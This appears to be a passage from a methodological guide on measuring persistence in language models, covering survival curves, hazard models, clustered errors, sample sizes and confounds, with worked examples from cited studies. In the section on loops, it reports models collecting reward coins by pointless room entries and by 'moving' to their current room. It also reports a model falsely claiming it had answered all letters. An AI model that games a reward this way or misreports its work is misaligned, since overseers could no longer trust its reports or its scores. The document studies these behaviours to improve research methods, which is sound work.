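A researcher can't fully apply the rule to a model with a fixed temperature. They can still compare it with other models at their defaults, but should describe the result as untested at other temperatures. Changing the reasoning effort is not a substitute for changing the temperature, because it affects how much the model writes before each choice as well as how varied the choices are.

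## Analysing the data: capped sessions, repeated samples and sample size

Ordinary averages and error bars are misleading for persistence data for two reasons. Many sessions reach the experimenter's limit, so their full length is unknown. Many also share a prompt wording or a saved transcript, so they are not independent.

### Ten capped sessions

Suppose a researcher runs ten free sessions, each with an exit tool and a limit of 10 turns (all numbers are invented). The model leaves five sessions at turns 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7, and the other five reach the limit. The lengths of the capped five are censored, because the model would have continued past turn 10 for an unknown number of turns.

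Leaving out the censored sessions gives a mean of 4.0 turns, which describes only the sessions that ended early. The standard alternative is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of sessions still running after each turn. Its value at each turn is the previous value multiplied by the share of remaining sessions that continue.

| Turn | Sessions still running | Stops | Share that continue | Curve after the turn |
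|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10/10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7/7 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6/6 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.50 |
| 8 to 10 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 | 0.50 |

The median is the first turn at which the curve falls to 0.50 or below, which here is turn 7. If the last of the five early sessions had continued, the curve would have ended at 0.60, and the researcher could have reported only that the median was more than 10 turns.

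The area under the curve is the restricted mean, the average number of turns a session lasts up to the cap. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) calculates it by adding up the curve's height at the start of each turn. For the ten sessions, that is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 7.0. This equals the plain average of the recorded lengths because no session was censored before the cap.

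The hazard gives a different figure. The sessions contain 70 turns in total, and the model stopped at five of them. If the hazard is the same at every turn, its best estimate is 5/70, or about 7.1%, and the mean stay without a cap is 70/5 = 14 turns.

The model used an average of 7.0 of the 10 turns available, a figure that requires no assumption about later turns. The estimate of 14 turns for uncapped sessions holds only if the hazard stays at 7.1% after turn 10, where there are no data. A constant hazard fits the first ten turns, since it predicts that 48% of sessions would still be running at the cap, and five of the ten were. But if those five had all stopped at turn 11, the mean would be 7.5, and if they had all stopped at turn 100, it would be 52. Even if the hazard is constant, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 6 to 42 turns, because only five sessions stopped.

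A restricted mean also depends on the cap. With a constant hazard of 1 in 14, it would be 7.3 turns under a 10-turn cap and 10.8 under a 20-turn cap, so restricted means are comparable only when the caps are the same.

### Crashes and full context windows

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censored sessions would have continued in the same way as those still running. A planned cap doesn't violate this assumption because it ends every session at the same turn, whatever the model is doing. A crash or a full context window may violate it, because either may depend on the model's behaviour. The window fills sooner when the model writes a lot, and a model in the middle of a large project may write more than one that is about to leave. Crashes may also be more common when the model runs complicated programs.

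Suppose one of the five capped sessions had instead filled its context window at turn 4. The curve ends at 0.47 if the researcher treats that session as censored, and at 0.40 if the researcher counts it as a stop. If the session would have reached the cap, the right figure is 0.50. Researchers should report all three figures. If they are far apart, the experiment probably needs a larger window or more reliable software, because no statistical method can recover what the model would have done.

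Eziz made the same distinction with Moltbook data, treating comments still unanswered at the planned end of the observation period as censored but checking the gap in the records separately.

### Hazard models

A curve describes one group of sessions. To compare several conditions at once, researchers can model the hazard at each turn, h(t), which is the probability of stopping at turn t for a session that has reached it. The share still running after turn t is then

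S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The usual discrete-time model is

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx

Here α_t sets the baseline for turn t, so stopping can be more common at some turns than others. The variable x marks the condition, for instance 1 for the new prompt and 0 for the old one. Its effect is β, and e^β is the odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 2 and a baseline hazard of 7.1%, the new prompt would raise the hazard to 13.3% and cut the share of sessions still running after ten turns from 48% to 24%.

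The researcher fits this as a logistic regression with one row for every turn of every session. The row contains a 1 if the model stopped at that turn and a 0 if it continued. The ten sessions above would give 70 rows with five 1s, and each capped session would contribute ten 0s. This lets the regression use the capped sessions without assuming how long they would have lasted. In a data set this small, most turns have no stops, so the researcher has to group turns instead of giving each its own baseline.

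A model can end an activity by switching to something else or by leaving the session. Researchers can estimate a separate hazard for each, and the two add up to the total hazard of the activity ending.

A single β is appropriate only if the condition has the same effect at every turn, and often it doesn't. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied several survival models to conversations in which a simulated user tried to talk nine language models out of correct answers. They treated the first answer that contradicted the original one as the event, and censored conversations with no such answer after eight follow-ups. The constant-effect assumption failed for important predictors, including measures of how much the user's prompts changed in meaning. In a persistence study, the simplest remedy is to estimate separate effects for early and late turns.

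Li and colleagues also found that abrupt changes between prompts raised the hazard, while a larger total change over the conversation was associated with a lower one. They suggest that models adapt. But some of their analyses summarised each conversation as a whole, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate change. Using the total number of notes in a session to predict its length would create the same problem. A statistical model can avoid it by using only the notes written before each turn and comparing sessions at the same turn.

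### Taking up an activity and staying with it

When researchers study one activity on a menu, the language model spends no time on it in many sessions. A two-part statistical model separates whether the language model starts the activity from how long it then continues. In an invented example, a language model opens the crossword in 80% of sessions and spends an average of 5 turns on it when it does, and opens the chess puzzle in 20% of sessions and spends an average of 20 turns on it when it does. Both activities average 4 turns across all sessions, even though the language model chooses the crossword more often and persists longer with chess once it starts.

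The first part can be a logistic regression on all sessions, with take-up as the outcome. The second is a survival analysis of the sessions in which the model took up the activity, counting turns from the first one spent on it. If the model opens a puzzle at turn 8 of a ten-turn session, the researcher can follow it for only three turns, so late starts lead to more censoring.

Comparisons in the second part need care even when the experimenter assigned the prompts at random. Suppose a friendlier description of the puzzle raises take-up from 20% to 80%, and the average stay falls. The description may have made the model less persistent, or it may have brought in sessions where the model was never likely to stay long. A researcher can avoid this problem by starting every session partway through the same puzzle, but that measures how long the model stays with an activity it did not choose.

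### A large study of waiting

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, give the fullest example of survival analysis on model behaviour over many turns. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight model families. Each run had up to 20 steps, and at each step the model received the number of minutes passed and answered that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating ended the run with a reward of 1, while waiting until the end gave a reward of 2.

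The prompts varied the model's supposed age and its attitude to sweets. The program also varied whether the model could see other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before answering. Together, these variations made 64 conditions for each model family.

The paper reports the share of early claims as 17.6%, but its count of 14,025 early claims is 16.6% of 84,540. The higher figure is probably an average over all 512 combinations of model and condition, which would weight each combination equally, regardless of its number of runs.

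About 6.2% of runs ended at the first opportunity, after which the hazard was mostly low. A constant hazard with the same total would be about 1% per step, which would fit these data badly. The appendix shows that the pattern also differed between models. GPT-4o mini had a low hazard almost throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small all had an early peak, and the hazard for Llama and Devstral rose again in the last few steps. A study that stopped after ten steps would have missed that second rise.

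The table gives the effects from the hazard model for all eight families together. An odds ratio above 1 means the language model was more likely to claim the reward at any given step.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 8.65 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 5.60 |
| No stated age, compared with adult | 0.90 |
| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets, compared with craves them | 0.26 |
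| No stated attitude, compared with craves them | 0.24 |
| Must question itself, compared with may | 1.10 |
| Alone, compared with seeing other agents | 0.99 |

The largest effects came from sentences that gave the model a character to play. Seeing other agents made no clear difference on average across models (p = 0.51), but the effect varied between models. When Manakina and colleagues analysed 19,200 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, working alone had an odds ratio of 0.78 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.83). Playing a child had an odds ratio of 66.3, far larger than the average across models. Researchers should estimate effects for each model before they report an average.

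Bogdanov and colleagues also report 17 steps as the median time to claim among the runs that claimed early, which is inconsistent with their other figures. The restricted mean over all runs is 16.47 steps. The 82.4% of runs that waited to the end lasted at least 19 steps each, so they contribute about 15.7 steps to that mean. The remainder implies an average of about 4.6 steps for the early claimers, but a median of 17 would require an average of at least 8.5.

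The reported median of 17 steps can't be the median of all runs, because most runs never claimed. The appendix gives the figure as 16.9785, but a median of whole steps must be a whole or half number. The appendix also labels similar medians as means across combinations. The 17 is therefore probably an average of 512 separate medians. The median for all runs lies beyond the end of the experiment and should be reported as "not reached in 20 steps".

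The methods suit free sessions well, but the results are not evidence of persistence in the sense used here. Waiting earned twice the reward and was the better answer under the stated rules, so a model that waited for all 20 steps may only have understood them. The model also had nothing else to do in the meantime. In a free session, the model must be able to leave at any turn without losing anything.

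### Sessions that share a wording

Sessions with the same prompt wording tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information than a session with a new wording. The within-wording correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between wordings. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, gives a formula by the survey statistician Kish for the design effect, the factor by which such grouping reduces the sample. As stated in *GYROval* (2026), it is

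design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of sessions per wording. With 10 wordings, 20 sessions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7. The 200 sessions carry about as much information as 200/6.7, or 30, independent ones. The table shows what other designs would give with the same correlation.

| Wordings | Sessions per wording | Total sessions | Effective sample size |
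|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 154 |

With ten wordings, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, however many sessions the researcher runs. Ten wordings are enough to show whether wording matters, but a researcher who needs a precise average should use more wordings and fewer sessions of each.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, although the evidence comes from a different kind of task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt. For the number of ideas, differences between models accounted for 51% of the variation and repeated sampling for 34%. Prompts accounted for about 31% of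 the variation left after excluding differences between models. For originality, the same calculation gives 82%, which would reduce the 200 sessions to about 12. Some prompts differed in much more than wording, for example by asking the model to play a highly creative person, so the correlation for prompts with the same meaning may be lower.

The ten invented invitations in the section on wording had a correlation of only about 0.05, so their 200 sessions would be equivalent to just over 100 independent ones. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation in a pilot study before they choose a design.

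Repeated judgements of a transcript are also correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Asking a model ten times where an activity ends is therefore a poor substitute for a second coder.

Whether to adjust for shared wording depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a claim covers only the ten invitations in the study, the researcher can treat them as fixed, and the 200 sessions give a fairly precise average. Most claims about persistence are broader. If a claim covers neutral invitations in general, the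 ten are a small sample from a large population.

Similarly, a correlation between persistence and capability across 20 models rests on only 20 observations, however many sessions the researcher runs with each.

### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. For sessions grouped by wording, the formula is

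SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of sessions, s_i and s_j are the scores of two different sessions with the same wording, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum counts every such pair in both orders. If sessions with the same wording tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On three benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones.

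This formula works poorly with few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. With ten wordings and the same number of sessions for each, it is simpler to average the sessions for each wording and treat the ten averages as the data.

For the ten invented invitations, the average share of sessions lasting more than ten turns was 52%, and the standard deviation between invitations was 15.5 percentage points. The standard error is 15.5/√10, or 4.9 points. With only ten averages, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 41% to 63%. Wrongly treating all 200 sessions as independent would give a narrower interval, from 45% to 59%.

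*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) follows the same principle. Its main test compares 20 items, and the paper warns that testing individual runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

When two models receive the same wordings, the researcher should analyse the difference between them on each wording. If the two models' averages vary equally across wordings and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison without extra samples. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can increase the differences between prompts.

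A mixed model includes the groups in the analysis itself. For the hazard model, the researcher adds a term for each wording:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx + u_w

The term u_w raises or lowers the hazard for wording w, and in the model these terms follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Fitting the model estimates how much wordings differ as well as the effect β. It also pulls the estimate for a wording with few sessions towards the overall average, which makes extreme results from small groups less misleading.

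Mixed models are especially useful when groups overlap. If a study combines ten invitations with ten exit descriptions at random, two sessions may share an invitation but not an exit description. The model can include one term for the invitation and another for the exit description.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| About ten wordings with equal numbers of sessions | Averages per wording |
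| 50 or more wordings, and only the average effect matters | Clustered standard errors |
| Overlapping groups, unequal group sizes, or interest in the spread between wordings | Mixed model |
| Very few sessions or groups | Bayesian mixed model, with its starting assumptions stated |

Keller and colleagues found that mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but this gain depends on additional assumptions. Mixed models can also show where variation comes from. In an example from their report, published by the US standards agency NIST, language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions. On one set they were more consistent when they repeated the same question, and on the other their results varied less from question to question. Similarly, two activities could have the same median length, but one might depend heavily on the invitation while the other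 might vary widely even when the invitation stays the same.

### What small samples allow

When every run gives the same result, the ordinary standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty, so it is better to use an exact interval. If a model does something with probability p, the probability that it does so in all three of three independent runs is p³. That probability is 2.5% when p is 0.29, so the lower end of the exact 95% interval is 29%. For ten out of ten runs, the lower end is 69%.

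*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests several kinds of interval on simulated data with known answers. Ordinary intervals were usually too narrow, and even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. The table gives the lower ends of the intervals when all runs agree. Its Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate is equally likely.

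| Result | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The choice of interval method matters with three runs but makes little difference with 20 or more. Three of Szeider's six models followed the same pattern in all three of their runs. Taken alone, each model's result is compatible with a true rate of that pattern well below half. The intervals also assume that the researcher specified the pattern before seeing the runs.

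Comparing two models takes many more sessions. Suppose 50% of Model A's sessions and 65% of Model B's last more than ten turns. A researcher needs about 170 independent sessions per model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With five sessions per wording and a correlation of 0.3 between sessions that share a wording, the design effect is 2.2, so the requirement rises to about 374 sessions per model, spread over 75 wordings. Using the same wordings for both models would reduce this number. With a separate set of ten wordings for each model, no number of sessions would be enough, because the effective sample size would stay below 34 per model.

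The precision of a hazard model's estimates depends mainly on the number of stops. A study with 200 sessions but only ten stops provides little information about what affects stopping, and raising the turn limit may help more than adding sessions.

Researchers can also decide how many sessions to run as the results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that keeps sampling until a Bayesian interval is as narrow as the user requested. The researcher should choose the width in advance and should not stop just because a difference has become significant, since that makes false positives more likely.

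### Choosing the main measure and reporting the results

A persistence study can produce a dozen measures from one set of transcripts, including turns, tokens, tool calls and return rates. If a researcher tests ten independent measures and none has a real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Persistence measures overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

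The best protection is to choose one main measure, one main comparison and one analysis before collecting the data. In a capped session, a longer run might have come after the cap, so the longest unbroken run should be defined as, for example, "the longest run within 50 turns". The length of the first activity is easier to analyse because it is known exactly once the model switches or leaves.

For the other measures, the researcher can correct for the number of tests. Holm's method orders the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the strictest threshold for the smallest. With four tests, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and the researcher stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.300, only the first result counts as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives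 among the significant results, would count the first three as significant. The researcher can use it for exploratory work and Holm's method for firm conclusions.

Either correction should cover every comparison the researcher made. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that enforces this by testing all pairs of models together (190 pairs for 20 models), so a user can't correct for only the pairs that look interesting.

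A report should include the items below, along with the full prompts, coding rule and sampling settings. The examples are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Main measure and when it was chosen | Turns on the first activity, chosen before data collection |
| Sample at each level | One model, 40 wordings, 5 sessions per wording |
| Turn limit and reasons for ending | Limit of 50 turns; 120 exits, 70 sessions at the limit, 7 full context windows, 3 crashes |
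| Take-up, separately from duration | The model began an activity in 184 of 200 sessions |
| Median, or a statement that it was not reached | 18 turns |
| Restricted mean and its limit | 22 turns out of a possible 50 |
| Survival curve | Plotted with the number of activities still under way at turns 10, 20, 30 and 40 |
| Interval and how it allows for grouping | 95% interval for the restricted mean from 19 to 25 turns, based on averages per wording |
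| Correlation within wordings | 0.2 |
| Effect of unplanned endings | Restricted mean of 21 turns if they count as stops, 23 if they count as reaching the limit |
| All other measures and comparisons | Eight, with Holm's correction |
| Data | One row per turn, with session, wording, activity and reason for ending |

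## Ruling out instruction-following, loops and lack of skill

A good analysis can show how long a model continues an activity, but not why. The model may continue because something in the prompt acts as an instruction, because it is repeating itself, or because it misunderstands its options. All three happened in an experiment by Tagliabue and Dung, and their session-by-session records show how easily each can be mistaken for persistence.

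### Four rooms of letters

The experiment took place in a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the model. In one room, the letters were about topics the model had named in reply to the baseline prompts. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks such as listing facts, and criticism that belittled the model. Each session began with a tour that showed the model the first 25 words of every letter. The model could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and reason. It replied to every letter it read, and the program prompted it for a diary entry every 30 seconds.

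Tagliabue and Dung ran Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the free condition, entering a room cost nothing. In the cost condition, the program began charging for entry once the model had read four letters, and gave it 200 coins to spend. The room of preferred topics cost 20 coins, coding and repetitive tasks cost 10 each, and criticism cost 2. In the reward condition, the model started with no coins and, once it had read four letters, earned them by entering rooms. Preferred topics paid 2 coins, coding and repetitive tasks 10 each, and criticism 20. Sessions lasted 20 minutes for the two newer models and 10 minutes for Sonnet 3.7.

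The table shows the average number of letters read per session in each room and the average share of each session's letters that came from the preferred room.

| Model and condition | Preferred topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism | Preferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4, costs | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4, rewards | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 33% |
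| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4, costs | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4, rewards | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7, costs | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7, rewards | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 19% |

The letter counts are averages over the individual sessions. A few differ from the averages printed in the paper, mainly for Opus 4 with costs, where the paper gives 3.5, 3.1 and 4.0 for the last three rooms.

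With nothing to pay or earn, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured their preferred topics, while Sonnet 3.7 read about equally in every room. With costs, Sonnet 4's reading in its preferred room fell from 9.8 letters to 3.8. The 95% interval for that drop is about 2 to 10 letters, even with only ten sessions in each condition. Opus 4 read slightly more preferred letters with costs than without, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Preferred letters still made up a smaller share of its reading, because its reading in the other rooms grew faster.

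Rewards drew both Sonnet models to the criticism room. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 still preferred its own topics, reading an average of 3.6 letters on those topics and 3.3 letters of criticism. That is doubtful, because Opus 4 read more letters of criticism than preferred letters in five sessions, fewer in four and the same number in one.

### What a price adds, and what the coins failed to add

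Counting what a model does in its free time can't distinguish a strong inclination from a weak one with no competition. A model might read ten letters about philosophy because it is strongly drawn to the topic, or because nothing else in the building is any better. If it has to give something up to continue, the most it will give up indicates how strong the inclination is. Animal researchers apply the same idea by putting a weighted door in front of food.

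Tagliabue and Dung argue that the preferred room drew many visits for its price. They cite research on consumer demand in which a 10% rise in price typically reduces purchases by about 10%, and reason that a room ten times as expensive as another should have attracted almost no visits. But people in that research could spend their money on other things. The models' coins only bought entry to rooms, and the models had plenty of them. In the eight cost sessions with a recorded final balance, Opus 4 had an average of 154 of its 200 coins left.

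Models also paid only to enter a room, so one that had paid once could read all 20 letters, and one already in the preferred room when charging began could stay for free. In one session, Opus 4 read four preferred letters and finished with 198 coins, so its only payment was 2 coins to enter the criticism room. Sonnet 3.7 twice finished with 188 coins, which means it had spent too little to have paid for the preferred room. An entry fee can also prolong a stay, because a model that leaves has to pay again to come back.

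Tagliabue and Dung themselves have doubts about the coins. They never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left, even though the program had displayed its balance. Sonnet 4 did not understand that one payment covered a whole visit. The researchers add that a model might not treat a cost as something bad. Opus 4 may not have treated the criticism as bad either, since it often wrote that the critical letters gave it valuable insight.

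They reply that if the models had only been collecting coins, all three should have done so equally. This defence is weak because the models may also have differed in how well they understood the rules.

### Instruction-following

In more than 95% of test runs before the main sessions, Sonnet 3.7 stopped exploring after 300 to 400 seconds and wrote that it had answered every letter, when most were still unread. Tagliabue and Dung tried two changes to the prompt to correct this, but dropped both. When they added a counter, "You have read X out of 20 letters", the model finished every letter in a room before moving on. When the prompt stated that there were 80 letters in total, the model treated this as an instruction to read all 80.

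With the counter, a model that happened to enter the coding room first would have read 20 coding letters in a row. Its longest unbroken run would have made it look devoted to coding, although the counter alone could explain that run.

The final prompt still included the line "You are an AI agent reading letters", which describes a job. In four of its ten free sessions, Sonnet 3.7 read exactly two letters in each room, which looks more like an inspection than free time.

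The first check is to tell the model it may stop at any time, for any reason, and to remove cues about progress, including counters, totals, percentages, checklists and labels such as "unread". Some activities have built-in cues, like the numbered clues in a crossword. For these, the experimenter can run versions with and without a count of the remaining clues. If the model reads 18 letters with a counter and 6 without (invented figures), the counter accounts for two-thirds of the apparent persistence. The permission to stop should appear in the list of actions at every turn, because a sentence in the opening prompt may drop out of the context.

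Another check is to vary who benefits from the work. *Social Priors* (2026) offered models the same tasks in several versions, in which a user needed the result, a third party would use it, the model did the task for its own interest, nobody would read the result, or the model could choose freely. The model could also opt out. The experiment measured choices between tasks, but the versions would work equally well in a persistence study. If a model writes for 20 turns when a user needs the text and for 3 when nobody will read it, it persists mostly to serve the user. The version about the model's own interest needs care because it suggests how an interested model would behave.

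Explicit cues can change behaviour where a supposed preference does not. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives, to work out each model's ranking. The models then wrote texts for competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Three other models judged the texts without seeing the outcomes. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written with an added plea for maximum effort won 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Even texts written when the model was called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

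The study measured quality, not duration, and a promise of funding in a prompt may have little influence on a model. Still, the results suggest that researchers should check whether a stray sentence in the prompt explains a model's behavior before attributing it to a preference.

Giving the model permission to stop doesn't completely rule out instruction-following. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when the prompt in a deception experiment supplies a goal, that goal is enough to explain the behaviour, so the behaviour is no evidence that the model has a goal of its own. The same applies to any free session whose prompt mentions exploring, reading or creating.

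### Loops

Each model repeated itself differently. Sonnet 3.7 sent waiting messages. Sonnet 4 often read several letters in the first ten minutes, then stopped and wrote one philosophical diary entry after another, describing "a curious state of completion". In the reward condition, all three models at some point collected coins by entering rooms without reading anything.

In one session, Sonnet 3.7 earned 1,842 coins and read eight letters. No entry paid more than 20 coins, so the session must have included at least 93 paid entries. Sonnet 4 found that it could collect the reward by "moving" to the room it was already in, and finished one session with 1,162 coins and 11 letters read.

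The program contributed to these loops. It kept only the last 100 actions in the model's context and gave the number of letters in a room only at the start, so the number eventually dropped out of the context. The diary requests also made a model with nothing left to do keep writing about itself twice a minute. But Opus 4 ran on the same code and mostly did not get stuck, so the models differed too. Running some sessions with the full history would show how many of the loops came from the 100-action limit.

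As with tool calls, the experimenter checks for a loop by looking at whether each turn produces new content or changes the state of the work. The experimenter has to define which changes count for each activity. A coin balance rises with every pointless entry, so an automated check that accepted any change would count coin collecting as progress. For the letters, the relevant changes are a newly read letter and a reply to it. For programming, they might be a changed file or a test that now passes.

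Reflection is harder to judge because entries can look alike and still differ in content. Tagliabue and Dung report that Sonnet 4's entries were similar in tone and structure, yet each drew on different realisations from earlier in the session. A coder should compare each entry with all the previous ones and mark whether it adds a claim, question or example. Comparing it with only the last entry would miss a model that alternates between two texts.

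A model can also repeat itself because the repeated action works. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models choose their own goals in a learning task. People gradually explored and learned to reach a variety of goals. Most of the models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. A model that produces the same successful result 30 times isn't stuck in the way Sonnet 3.7 was, but the turns after the first add little.

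### Lack of skill

A misunderstanding can shorten or lengthen a stay. Sonnet 3.7 stopped reading because it had wrongly concluded that no letters were left, which a researcher could mistake for a loss of interest. In trials with costs, Sonnet 4 sometimes paid to enter its preferred room, read nothing and paid to enter again. It also misread the list of actions and stalled, so some of the drop in its preferred reading may reflect confusion rather than the price. At other times it announced that it would visit another room but kept reading where it was, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the setup or the model was at fault.

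The weaker models that quit early in Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions raise the same problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, so it tests capability first. A persistence study should do the same by first assigning models everything they would need to do in a free session.

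| Assigned pretest | What a failure could look like in a free session |
|---|---|
| Enter a room once and read three letters | Early loss of interest |
| Stop partway and go to another room | Persistence with the first activity |
| Return and open the next unread letter | No wish to return |
| Use the exit option | A very long session |
| State what the next letter will cost | Indifference to the price |

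The pretest should run in separate sessions so that its instructions don't carry over. It should also include some long runs, because Sonnet 3.7's trouble began after five minutes or more and a three-turn test would have missed it. The number of trials limits what the pretest can rule out. A model that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials has a 95% interval for its success rate from about 75% to nearly 100%, which is enough to rule out general incompetence but not occasional confusion.

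Skill may influence the choice of activity even when the model understands everything. In the comments under *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's study, its author suggests that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. A model could also stay with puzzles it can solve and leave those it can't. Experimenters can reduce this effect by comparing activities on which the model succeeds about equally often.

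### Raising the price in steps

A model that passes all these checks may still have only a weak inclination. A researcher can test this by penalising the behaviour, raising the penalty in steps, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the penalty rises.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) varied incentives in steps in a simple game. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing capacity or shutdown, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time of varying length. The researchers ran every scenario 50 times at each intensity with eight models. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 26 showed no trade-off, and only five showed the large, orderly change the researchers required for a coherent preference.

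The zero setting was a valuable control because a model has no reason to give up points for free time of zero length. Yet the fitted curve for GPT-4o implies that the model chose the highest number only about 10% of the time at that setting. It was apparently reacting to the mention of free time, regardless of the amount. A persistence study should likewise include a penalty of zero, worded the same way as the other penalties.

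Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern and never gave up points for free time, however long. The prompt told it that its goal was to maximise points, so this result doesn't show that it places no value on free time. A free session that involves a trade-off should give the model no score to maximise.

Turns are a better currency than coins because the model can use them for other activities. Suppose a session has a budget of 30 units. A turn on the crossword uses one, two or three units, depending on the session, and a turn on any other activity uses one. If the model takes 12, 9 and 4 crossword turns at those rates (invented figures), the rate clearly affects its choices, and at two units per turn it still gives up 18 turns of something else. If it takes about 10 crossword turns at every rate, it may be strongly attached to crosswords or may be ignoring the rate. The pretest question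 about the rate helps to distinguish these two explanations.

A similar test offers the model an attractive alternative and needs no currency. Once the model has started the crossword, the program adds an activity that the model often chooses in other sessions. If the model stays with the crossword, it has passed up something it would probably have chosen, which is stronger evidence than staying when the only other option is sorting numbers. The program should announce only that the activity is available, because an enthusiastic description would be another cue.

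### Preferences or habits

Researchers can still dispute what to call a result that survives every check. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models experience anything. Tagliabue and Dung say readers can also treat their results as measures of behavioural tendencies. This usage has support in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's account that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that view, a model that keeps returning to a subject under many prompts and prices has a desire of some kind, whatever produced it.

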